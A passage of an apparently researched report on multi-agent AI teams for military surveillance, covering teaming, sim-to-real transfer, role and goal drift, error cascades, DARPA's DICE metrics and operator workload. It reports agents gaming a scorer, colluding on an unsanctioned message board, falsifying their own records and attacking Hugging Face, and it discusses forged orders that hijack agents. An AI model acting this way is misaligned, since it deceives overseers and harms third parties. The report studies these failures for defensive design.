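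A classic method gives the agent a list of teammate types and has it infer which type it has met from the teammate's behaviour. Suppose aircraft A starts with a 50 per cent probability that a replacement aircraft is a "north" type and 50 per cent that it is a "south" type. The replacement then banks left, which north types do 80 per cent of the time and south types 20 per cent. The probability of "north" rises to 80 per cent, and to 94 per cent after a second left bank, so A can take the south side. If the replacement is neither type, A may still become almost certain that it is one of them.

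Earlier methods also often required the agent to see the whole state or its teammates' actions, at least in training. *RecBayes* (2025) aims to remove that requirement, which matters for aircraft that lose sight of one another behind a headland. *HOLA-Drone* (2024) reports experiments in which small drones chase a target. Drones trained with its method coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than drones trained with the comparison methods, both in simulation and in real flight. This is encouraging, but a chase has one obvious goal, and an aircraft joining the coast watch would also have to find out which aircraft are refuelling and which stretch of coast is unwatched.

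*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) calls ad hoc coordination "a critical and unsolved challenge" and lists teammates that are themselves learning as one of the open problems. If two agents adjust to each other at the same time, what each has learned about the other may already be out of date. A simpler solution for a military team may be to write down the most important conventions, such as which aircraft passes to the north, and load them onto every aircraft. That only works for aircraft whose software accepts the same conventions, so it helps least when allies bring their own aircraft.

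Losing a teammate is a different problem from working with a new one. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated drones that carry a shared load on cables. They trained in teams of three to five, and the tests included teams of six and eight. These tests check whether a policy can handle a different team size, but not a cable going slack in mid-flight.

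### From simulation to real vehicles

Simulators get friction, wind, delays and sensor errors slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on those mistakes. The standard precaution is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulation so that the policy has to work under many slightly different conditions. The load-carrying simulation, for example, varied the stiffness of the cables and added errors of up to 5 per cent to positions and 30 per cent to velocities. Designers still have to think of the right things to vary and, for vessels at sea, they also lack good simulators. *Sim2Sea* (2026), which trains a single vessel to navigate congested waters, reports finding no open-source, high-performance simulator that models vessel dynamics and encounters accurately enough.

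Liu and colleagues measured the problem on two real ground vehicles. They trained policies only in simulation, then ran each method ten times on each of four tasks. One of the comparison methods varied the simulated physics. Two others, RMA and HIM, adapted during the run by inferring the real physics from recent movements, which is adaptation through memory. Subtracting the reported collisions and timeouts gives these success rates:

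| Task | Varied physics | RMA | HIM | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach random destinations on an open floor | 30% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Cross a field of obstacles | 70% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Pass one at a time through a narrow gate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Cross a maze | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

With the comparison methods, an action that moved a simulated vehicle 20 cm forward moved the real one only about 14 cm. The researchers suggest that RMA and HIM adapt too late, because a vehicle can react to a disturbance only after being pushed off course.

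In IDEA, the policy chooses a simple action such as "ahead one step", and a controller on the vehicle keeps correcting until it has moved roughly the right distance. The real step averaged 19.4 cm. The paper also derives a limit on how much the expected score can change between simulation and reality:

$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average error after one action, and $L$ measures how sharply the expected score changes with the vehicles' positions. With a discount of 0.99, the fraction is $99L$. The formula gives the worst case, but it shows why small errors matter over a long mission. If the controller halves $\epsilon$, the limit also halves.

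IDEA was tested under conditions that a battlefield would not offer. The vehicles got their positions from a motion-capture system, and the obstacles stood still. Before every action, the vehicles also waited for one of them to signal that both were ready. This removed timing differences but slowed the missions, and if jamming blocked the signal, both vehicles would stop. The experiment compared complete methods, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the controller and how much from the waiting. Ten runs per task is also a small sample, and in the obstacle field IDEA led the next best methods by only two runs.

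*CrazyMARL* (2025), which trained small quadcopters to carry a hanging load, also relied on motion capture. Each quadcopter ran its own copy of the policy and exchanged no messages with its partner, but the motion-capture system supplied the positions of the load and the teammates. The average error in holding position rose from 6.4 cm in still air to 7.7 cm in a wind of 3.5 metres per second. That is a 20 per cent increase, which is more than the paper's word "marginal" suggests but still small enough for most uses.

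Opponents make the transfer from simulation to real flight less predictable. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the two main training methods produced no failures or collisions in simulation, but problems appeared on real tracks, with fewer among drones that had trained by racing one another. One policy consistently lost real races against unfamiliar opponents, although each comparison covered only three races. The researchers consider a drone's performance against a new opponent hard to predict because it depends on what the other drone does.

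The capture-the-flag trials come closest to military conditions, with real boats on open water and opponents trying to win. The entries with hand-written rules beat those trained by deep reinforcement learning. The comparison was not quite even, because the developers of one rule-based entry improved their strategy during the first few days on the water, while the learning entries depended on training in a lightweight simulator. Beason and colleagues describe their conclusions as mostly qualitative and expect the gap to shrink. The trials took place in 2023, so they do not show that rules would still win. They do suggest that before developers claim learning helps, their trained agents should have to beat a good set of simple rules on real vehicles.

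### Learning from people

Writing a reward by hand is difficult, so researchers also let agents learn from people. The simplest method is demonstration, in which, for example, an operator steers an aircraft around a headland several times and the software copies her. Copying works poorly in situations she never demonstrated, and it reproduces her mistakes.

Another method is to ask for preferences. The operator compares two recorded patrols, $i$ and $j$, and chooses the better one. The software learns a reward function that gives them total rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, and estimates the probability that $j$ is better as

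$$P(j\text{ better than }i)=\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

If $j$ scores one point more than $i$, the probability that the person prefers $j$ is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices, and the agents can then train on the learned reward. In principle they can do better than the person who taught them, because they learn what she wanted to achieve.

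Ranking hundreds of runs by hand would take a person a long time. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) ranks them automatically for a capture-the-flag game between boats. People demonstrate by choosing between ready-made behaviours such as "attack" and "defend", and the software learns to imitate their choices. It then plays many games, mixing in more and more random choices, and assumes that more randomness makes play worse. This can be false if the demonstrators were bad players, so the software discards comparisons that contradict the score. The learned reward must also be lower at the end of a lost game than at the start. The researchers report much better reward learning than an earlier method in simulation, and they also tried a policy on real boats. But the method still needs someone to define a score, which is easier for capture the flag than for a military operation.

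Corrections are quick to give but hard to interpret. Suppose the commander pulls aircraft four back from the fishing zone. The software could learn to avoid the zone's edge, to stop following the boat it was following, or to follow more slowly at dusk. If the software only stores the correction as a note in memory, she can delete it later, but if engineers use the correction to retrain the weights, its effect is much harder to remove.

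In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) set out a research agenda. The researchers, mainly from the Army Research Laboratory, want command-and-control staff to use all these methods to train software that drafts plans, but they identify gaps. Existing methods for teams of agents typically rely on a fixed numerical objective or on demonstrations given in advance, so people cannot guide the agents throughout training. Most methods for learning from people assume one teacher, or treat several as if they were one. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer might want aircraft four to stay with a boat while the logistics officer wants it home to refuel. Averaging their feedback could teach the aircraft to follow the boat for half the distance, which neither officer wants. Madison and colleagues suggest that software might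 weight feedback by expertise, but they leave open how it should handle conflicts or recognize a vital warning that only a few people give.

The *Human-Machine Teaming and Understanding* page from ArtIAMAS at the University of Maryland lists related Army-linked projects, including ones on human trainers for multi-agent learning and new tactics for combat vehicles. The page gives anticipated outcomes but no results.

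### Can people and agents learn together?

*Co-learning* means that people and machines adapt to each other over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model of it for military planning. Six quantities rise and fall together: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. The equation for authority $U$ is

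$$\dot U=0.45\,T+0.35\,S-0.25\,\sigma,$$

where $\dot U$ is the rate of change, $T$ is trust, $S$ is shared awareness and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about the environment. The numbers are the researchers' settings for a hypothetical strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city.

The equation is meant to raise authority with trust and awareness, and lower it when uncertainty spikes. This aim is sensible, but the equation does not guarantee it. At the start of the example, $T$ is 0.40 and $S$ is 0.25, so the first two terms add up to 0.2675. If uncertainty is measured from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to be, the last term cannot exceed 0.25. Authority would therefore keep rising even at maximum uncertainty, unless another part of the model prevented this. The workload equation, as printed, has a similar problem, because it makes workload fall when the person does more of the work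 by hand.

In the simulated hour of planning, authority rose, then fell sharply after trust collapsed. A score that weighed military advantage against expected civilian harm was positive only 44 per cent of the time, so the model's output was to delay, abandon or replan the strike. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but no people or working AI system took part, so they have shown only that equations with chosen numbers can produce a plausible story. The model also does not specify what changes in the AI when its competence rises. A note in memory and new weights would have the same effect on the equation, but a commander should treat them very differently.

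Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment with people, which had a less encouraging result. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025), 45 participants, some from the Netherlands Defence Academy, worked with a robot to rescue simulated earthquake victims. The person and the robot each had knowledge the other lacked. For example, the robot could tell when another tremor was coming, while the person knew that mud slowed them both down. One group had to learn from what the robot did. In the other group, the robot also explained itself and gave instructions, and a headquarters sent questions that prompted people to reflect.

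When asked how to tell that a tremor was coming, 78 per cent of the guided group answered correctly, compared with 36 per cent of the other group. But the guided group did not rate the collaboration more highly, and they reported a higher mental load, 9.7 against 6.6 on a 20-point scale. The only significant difference in team performance was that tremors hit them less often. That may partly reflect obedience rather than understanding, since the robot could tell them to walk to the nearest doorway.

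The experiment shows that better understanding does not always improve performance, but it does not show that improvement is rare. Everyone rescued all the victims, so the number saved could not reveal a difference between the groups, and the training was short. The robot's learning was also programmed in advance. It "learned" to avoid mud once the person told it to. The study therefore tested how people learn about a machine that changes in a few planned ways. A machine that changed in unplanned ways would probably be harder to understand. Guidance may also not help everyone equally. *Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and Huang, 2024), another study of co-learning, found that the AI's feedback and the design of the work could have unequal and potentially negative effects, depending on people's capacity for cognitive reflection.

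People in the rescue experiment also kept inventing reasons for what the robot did. When it sheltered in a doorway, some thought it was doing nothing, and one person who saw it cross mud assumed it had permission. A supervisor could make the same mistake with an aircraft that has learned to avoid a cove because its radio fails there. On her screen, the aircraft may seem to have neglected the cove, so the aircraft should report what it has learned and let her decide whether to send another.

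## Do the agents keep to the goal they were given?

An aircraft that avoids a cove because its radio fails there may look negligent on the commander's screen but still be serving her goal. The more dangerous case is when every vehicle looks busy but the team has stopped doing what she asked. This can happen in at least five ways, even when her order was clear.

| Failure | How it could happen on the coast watch |
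|---|---|
| A measurable stand-in replaces the real goal | Aircraft fly faster to shorten the gap between looks, and their images become too blurred to show small boats |
| An agent drifts from its role | The agent that should check boats' speeds starts deciding which boats matter |
| Errors pass from agent to agent | One agent logs a boat at 15 knots instead of 30, and the others plan around the wrong figure |
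| Agents settle on conduct nobody ordered | Agents copy one another's habit of waiting for a second look before they report, and reports miss the two-minute deadline |
| An adversary feeds the team false information | A fast boat transmits the identity of a fishing vessel |

### When the score replaces the goal

Software needs a measurable goal, which is rarely exactly what the commander wants. Researchers call this mismatch *goal misspecification*. As we saw, a team could satisfy the reporting rule by pointing its cameras inland, but the problem also occurs with sensible scores.

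Suppose the score is the time between two looks at the same stretch of coast. An aircraft completes its sweep in 213 seconds at 25 metres per second and in 152 seconds at 35 metres per second, so flying faster improves the score by more than a quarter. But suppose the aircraft recognises a small boat on 90 per cent of its passes at the lower speed and on 50 per cent at the higher one. It then gets a useful look at each stretch every 237 seconds on average at the lower speed and every 305 seconds at the higher one, so flying faster makes the watch worse despite the better score.

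Better software doesn't solve this, because it finds the higher speed sooner. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) worry that as models improve, most of their remaining errors could come from the gap between the training objective and the one people intended. They did not test this, since their tasks had well-defined right answers.

### Role drift

*Role drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned role or mission over many steps. It can begin in training, when a team is rewarded only for the final result. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small teams of language models this way. In one team, the first model was supposed to split a hard question into simpler ones for a weaker model to answer. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of simpler questions that already contained the answer, from 14 to 60 per cent.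 When the researchers penalised the first model for leaving its role, 86 per cent of the apparent gain in accuracy disappeared.

In the other team, one model had to answer from passages that a search had found. The researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer. Before this training, the model followed them 86 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so only 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50.6 per cent expected of a model that ignores the passages, so it was answering from memory. An agent on the coast could similarly stop judging boats from today's images and go by what boats in that cove usually do. It would usually be right, but it would be wrong when a smuggler or an enemy tried something new.

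Cao and colleagues measure drift by comparing how likely the model is to produce a next word $v$ with its role instructions and with neutral ones:

$$u(v)=\log p(v\mid\text{role})-\log p(v\mid\text{neutral}).$$

If the role instructions make the word "unclear" three times as likely, $u$ is 1.10. If they make it only 1.05 times as likely after training, $u$ has fallen to 0.05 and the instructions have almost stopped working. The penalty grows as these values move away from where they started. The method assumes that the instructions worked properly initially, and it requires the model's word probabilities, which the vendor of a closed model may not give to an armed force.

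Agents can also drift while they work, even though their weights don't change. *ATC* (2026) points out that an agent's role instructions stay the same length while the shared conversation keeps growing. In its pilot analysis, leaving one's own role correlated strongly (0.76) with moving into another agent's. So after hours of reading the planner's messages, the speed checker is more likely to start planning patrols than to do something random. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another kind of drift, in which a temporary subtask displaces the overall goal. Its example is a search agent that keeps looking up a topic after it has found what it needed. Similarly, an aircraft might keep photographing a boat whose speed it had already confirmed.

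*Drift No More* (2026) reports tests on teams of ten and twelve agents, in which a language model judged whether each agent stayed within its assigned authority. Teams with only written role instructions scored 69 to 74 per cent, while those with more structured roles scored 77 to 82 per cent. The teams with only written instructions also used the latest valid information in only about half of the turns that depended on it. On the coast, failing to use it would mean acting on a boat's old position. These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about why the same run failed.

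Other measures don't use the judge but have their own gaps. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that partly measures how well each agent's identity predicts the type of task it handles. The index falls if agents start doing a bit of everything. But if the speed checker and the planner swapped jobs, identity would predict the type of task just as well, so this part of the index would show no drift.

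### Inherited drift

A mission of six hours or more may require one agent to take over from another and inherit its log. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that log shows an agent that has already strayed from its goal. The agents managed simulated investments and had to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, but seven newer model versions showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

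The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps and continued for ten more. Two that had resisted the pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, continued the older model's drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the goal changed midway. Clearer instructions helped some models, GPT-5-mini most of all.

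Each model had only ten runs in a trading game, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about what an armed force would buy now. The design of the test matters more, because a developer who tests each agent from a clean start would have passed most of these models. On the coast, a relief planner might read two hours of entries about one boat and conclude that following it was the mission. A safer handover would give the relief planner the original order and the current positions, and leave the old log in an archive. But the planner would then lose useful information, such as which coves the team had already checked.

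An earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), which measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens, points to a cause. The deeper agents got into a long record, the more they tended to match its patterns. For example, an agent that has seen "follow the boat" forty times is likely to write it again.

### How errors pass from agent to agent

Teams of language models often fail, even on office and coding tasks where nobody tries to deceive them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 recorded runs of seven widely used frameworks and found failure rates from 41 to 86.7 per cent. It sorted the causes into 14 types, including agents misunderstanding one another and results going unchecked. The frameworks and tasks varied, so the range cannot be used to predict how often a particular team would fail. Redesigning the workflow improved one system by 9.4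 per cent, which suggests that organisation matters but that one such change leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Many failures are hard to notice. In the tests *MAESTRO* describes, failed runs often finished without any explicit error signal. After such a run, a commander would receive a normal-looking report that no fast boats had passed.

The largest recent sample of failures between agents comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in which several models discussed questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 that went beyond one round of discussion. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9 per cent of these discussions, and something went wrong in how they reached agreement in 83.4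 per cent.

The first of those figures is less striking than it looks, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful runs, labelled without knowledge of the outcome, is more useful:

| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
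| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after correction | 8% | 60% |

Successful teams reasoned badly as often as failed ones, but differed in what happened afterwards. Problems with agreement usually began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Groups that agreed too early were then more likely to ignore a tool's result or a correction. For example, if the first agent watching a coast calls a boat a trawler and two others go along with it, they may dismiss a later radar reading of 30 knots, too fast for a trawler, as a radar fault.

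*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that how a team is organised affects how it is likely to fail. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, agents criticised one another's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, but they match the larger study. A planning staff could therefore put checks between the stages of a sequence, and before agents first exchange views in a debate.

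### What 99 per cent reliability is worth

Suppose a mission takes 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the mission. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

An agent that seems excellent at each step would therefore fail almost two out of three missions. Real missions break both assumptions behind this kind of calculation, so it is not a reliable forecast, though people often quote it as one.

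Steps are rarely independent. In an extreme case, a bad map might cause an agent to get every step wrong on one mission in a hundred, while it gets every step right on the other 99. Its average reliability per step is still 99 per cent, but 99 per cent of its missions succeed. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, which drops to 13 per cent if a growing log full of old errors reduces reliability to 97 per cent in the second half of the mission.

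A single mistake also does not always ruin the mission. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of their successful runs. If a checker catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But if it also changes one right answer in fifty to a wrong one, as happens when a confident majority overrules the agent that was right, success falls to 12 per cent, well below the 37 per cent the team would manage without a checker. Because most steps are right to begin with, a checker must very rarely change a correct answer.

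### DARPA's measure of coherence

To follow drift over long missions in DICE, DARPA proposes splitting an agent's error into two parts. *Bias* is the difference between the agent's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The proposed measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

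Suppose a boat is travelling at 30 knots and two agents estimate its speed repeatedly. Agent A estimates 20 knots every time. Its bias is 10 knots, its error is 100 and its variance is zero, so its incoherence is 0, the best possible score. Agent B estimates 28, 30 and 32 knots equally often. Its average is right and its error is only about 2.7, but all of that error is variance, so its incoherence is 1, the worst possible score. B is clearly the better agent. A would never report the boat, because 20 knots is below the commander's threshold of 25.

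The measure is useful because other agents can plan around a teammate whose behaviour is steady. But it does not detect a steady departure from the goal, so a planner that abandoned the watch to follow boats on every mission would score as perfectly coherent. It also misses deception that works consistently. If a false identity fools an agent every time, the error is all bias. DARPA presents the ratio as one option, asks bidders for others, and will also score mission success, where a consistently wrong agent should lose points.

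DARPA also mentions using a *role vector*. Engineers run the model on the same question with and without its role instructions, then subtract one set of internal signals from the other. The result is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the role. Software can monitor whether the agent's signals still follow that direction and push them back if they don't. This could in principle detect a steady departure from the role that the ratio misses. The method requires access to the model's internals, so for closed models DARPA suggests keeping the agent in its role through memory, context and incentives instead.

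Hägele and colleagues have already used the same ratio on existing models, with at least 30 samples per question on most tasks. In science questions, coding and safety tests, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter. Larger models made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions their remaining errors were no more consistent. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but a commander would find such failures difficult to predict on a six-hour mission.

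In Phase 1 of DICE, agents must keep to their roles over multiple reasoning steps while not under attack. In Phase 2, they must do so for 1,000 steps while misleading context encourages them to leave their roles. Phase 3 extends this to 10,000 steps. DARPA counts steps instead of hours. It wants statistical guarantees that agents stay within bounds, but doesn't require them to behave identically every time. The coordination software would then plan only as many steps ahead as the guarantee covers. If agents could be relied on for 200 steps, for example, the team might reassign roles every 150.

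These targets are hard to meet. Under the simple assumptions above, to have a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, an agent can average no more than about one mistake in 9,500 steps. For the same chance over 10,000 steps, the limit is about one in 95,000. DARPA makes the task easier in one respect, because an agent may pass by detecting a suspicious message and refusing to act on it. But an enemy who knows this could send a stream of suspicious messages to keep the agents idle.

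### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a large group of agents doing something nobody ordered comes from outside the military. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

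The agents were supposed to work separately. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, one of them concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, and about 1,200 used it over the week. They soon found a general way to cheat, but mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify them if it detected the cheating. So they worked together to make their cheating look legitimate. Some deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

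Several of the five failures appear here together. The score replaced the goal of the test, a false belief about the scorer spread through the group, and the agents divided up the work without being told to. They were trying to get a good score, which is a more ordinary motive than the scale of what they did suggests. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified records of their own actions, but the falsifications that the investigators saw were easily noticed trials, and agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

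The evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that use. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully reflect why they acted.

The most relevant finding for military teams is how fast one agent's idea became common practice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had warned that interaction can both amplify the failures of single agents and create new ones. A team of software agents that plans operations under a numerical score also has a shared obstacle, a score and a way to communicate. Its members are supposed to communicate, so they would not need a secret board, and an improper agreement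 would be harder to spot among thousands of proper messages. DICE would eventually put 100,000 agents in this position and let them create further agents, though only in simulation.

Much of the incident does not apply to the twelve vehicles on the coast. The agents in July were taking a test that rewarded breaking into systems, and most of the activity came from one internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. An aircraft that runs a fixed behaviour tree cannot invent a plan to deceive its scorer, and it has no scorer during the mission unless somebody adds one. The aircraft could still develop a shared bad habit, such as the wait for a second look, but only from behaviours that engineers had already written.

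### Forged orders

An adversary can try to mislead a team about its situation or its orders. Language models are particularly vulnerable to being misled about orders because they receive both orders and evidence as text. An intercepted message that reads "all patrols return to base" is evidence about the enemy, but a model might take it as an instruction.

Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and then told them in a user message to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the first goal in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly abandoned it, although both had resisted 30 steps of pressure in the main experiment. So a model that withstands persuasion may still obey a direct contrary order. Obeying can be correct, because a user is normally entitled to give instructions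 and a commander has to be able to change the mission. The team therefore needs to know who sent the message. Ordinary software can check each message for a digital signature, pass it to the model as an order only if the signature is valid, and mark everything else as evidence. As with the aircraft's reports, a signature does not help once the enemy has captured the sender.

### Narrow roles, hard limits and cross-checks

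Many engineers would reply that agents don't need to be perfect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues this for business software. It assumes that agents will make errors and aims for reliability through redundancy and consensus. On the coast, each agent would get one narrow job, fixed software would enforce the limits, and several agents would check each important conclusion.

Cross-checks between agents help more when the agents' mistakes are independent. If three agents, each right 99 per cent of the time, vote on every step and make independent mistakes, the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37 to 97 per cent. It rises only to about 60 per cent if half of each agent's mistakes are ones that all three make together, because they use the same model or the same blurred image. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged several answers from one model, which reduced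 variance but left bias unchanged. Three copies of agent A would all agree on 20 knots, so a radar reading would be a better check than two extra copies.

Experiments by Pitre and colleagues support this part of the reply. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. A hierarchy stopped groups from going back and forth but did not make them right more often. Narrow roles may still be worthwhile because they make it easier to see which agent has strayed from its job, but this study gives little reason to expect them to improve answers. The models tested were mostly small or medium-sized, and stronger ones might use roles better.

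Hard limits are the most convincing part of the reply. An autopilot that blocks any route into the fishing zone will keep the aircraft out even if a planning agent has drifted, copied an error or accepted a forged message, as long as the autopilot has the aircraft's correct position. Richard and colleagues doubt broad claims about how AI agents will behave once fielded, but they think sufficiently mature methods could still support narrower ones, such as claims about a bounded mission or about limits that software enforces while the agents run. They also warn that outputs that are each valid can conflict once agents combine them. For example, one agent may be right to save radio time while another is right to wait for its message.

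A limit can only block actions that somebody anticipated, and it does little to prevent omissions. If all twelve vehicles stay out of the zone, keep their radios quiet and report no boats, they break no limits, whether the sea is empty or they have stopped looking. To check that they are still looking, the commander could send a friendly boat across the watched area at 30 knots, unannounced, and see whether a report arrives within two minutes.

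## How many agents can one person supervise?

The commander needs a few free minutes to send a friendly boat past the team and wait for the report. She may not get them if the twelve vehicles keep needing her attention. Armed forces that want one operator for a mixed fleet are assuming that the vehicles will need a person only rarely and briefly.

### The fan-out estimate

The usual starting point is *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two quantities. *Neglect time* $N$ is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it, and *interaction time* $I$ is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

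Suppose an aircraft needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine. During those nine minutes the operator can attend to nine other aircraft, at one minute each, before she has to return to the first. The total is

$$F=1+\frac{N}{I}=1+\frac{9}{1}=10.$$

To supervise a hundred aircraft one by one, she would need aircraft that work alone for 99 minutes, or she would have to deal with each in less than six seconds. Directing groups is more realistic. With ten groups of ten and one minute for each group, she could supervise a hundred aircraft by the formula. But if each aircraft needs help once every ten minutes, a group produces ten requests in that time, and she can handle only one, so the group has to settle the other nine itself. If she gives the whole team a single goal, the number of aircraft hardly matters, and her limit is the number of problems the team passes up to her.

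A high fan-out is not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the aircraft need help in turn. If the nine minutes and the one minute are instead averages, and the times vary randomly as queueing theory usually assumes, an operator with ten aircraft is idle for 17 per cent of the time, yet an aircraft that needs her waits two minutes on average. An average of only 7.5 aircraft are working at any moment, compared with the nine that the formula predicts. The average wait is half a minute with five aircraft and more than five minutes with fifteen.

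The operator also has to work out what has happened since she last looked. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. If she needs 30 seconds to rebuild it before each one-minute interaction, fan-out falls from ten to seven. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such delays to the estimate and tested it on simulated aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

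An operator's trust in the aircraft also affects her fan-out. If an aircraft can work alone for nine minutes but she checks it every four, her fan-out is five. If she overestimates the aircraft and returns after fifteen minutes, it may have been stuck for six minutes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

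A more basic objection for military teams is that neglect and interaction times help only if the operator can predict when each machine will need her. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes such prediction as impractical in much of combat. The aircraft in a team also depend on one another. If aircraft seven fails, six and eight have to change their routes, so one fault can produce three requests for her attention.

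Losing an aircraft may not reduce an operator's workload at first. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than when it had already been at the lower number. Changes of eight or more drones removed this effect, but accuracy fell when the number rose that much. The researchers suggest that designers could use large changes to "shock" an operator out of the leftover workload. That seems unwise for a military team, since some participants described such changes as stressful or panic-inducing. Participants also only had to watch the drones, which software can mostly do, so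 the experiment provides little evidence about giving orders or solving problems.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA's OFFSET programme tried this with real machines, and held its last field exercise in November 2021 in a mock town that the US Army uses for training at Fort Campbell. One team designed its system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), it ended up with 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 small aircraft. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns as commander and, in answer to their title's question, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concluded that one person can.

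The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and did not see the vehicles directly. At the start of a shift, the commander launched a plan the team had prepared, then added orders such as surveying a particular building. A central program usually chose which vehicles to send. On the day official visitors came, a plan with eight such orders sent out dozens of vehicles. The commander was therefore directing groups, which the fan-out formula suggests is necessary. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not rely on the program and had to pick vehicles one at a time.

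Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these into a workload score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores (3.1 per cent) reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour out of 17 hours.

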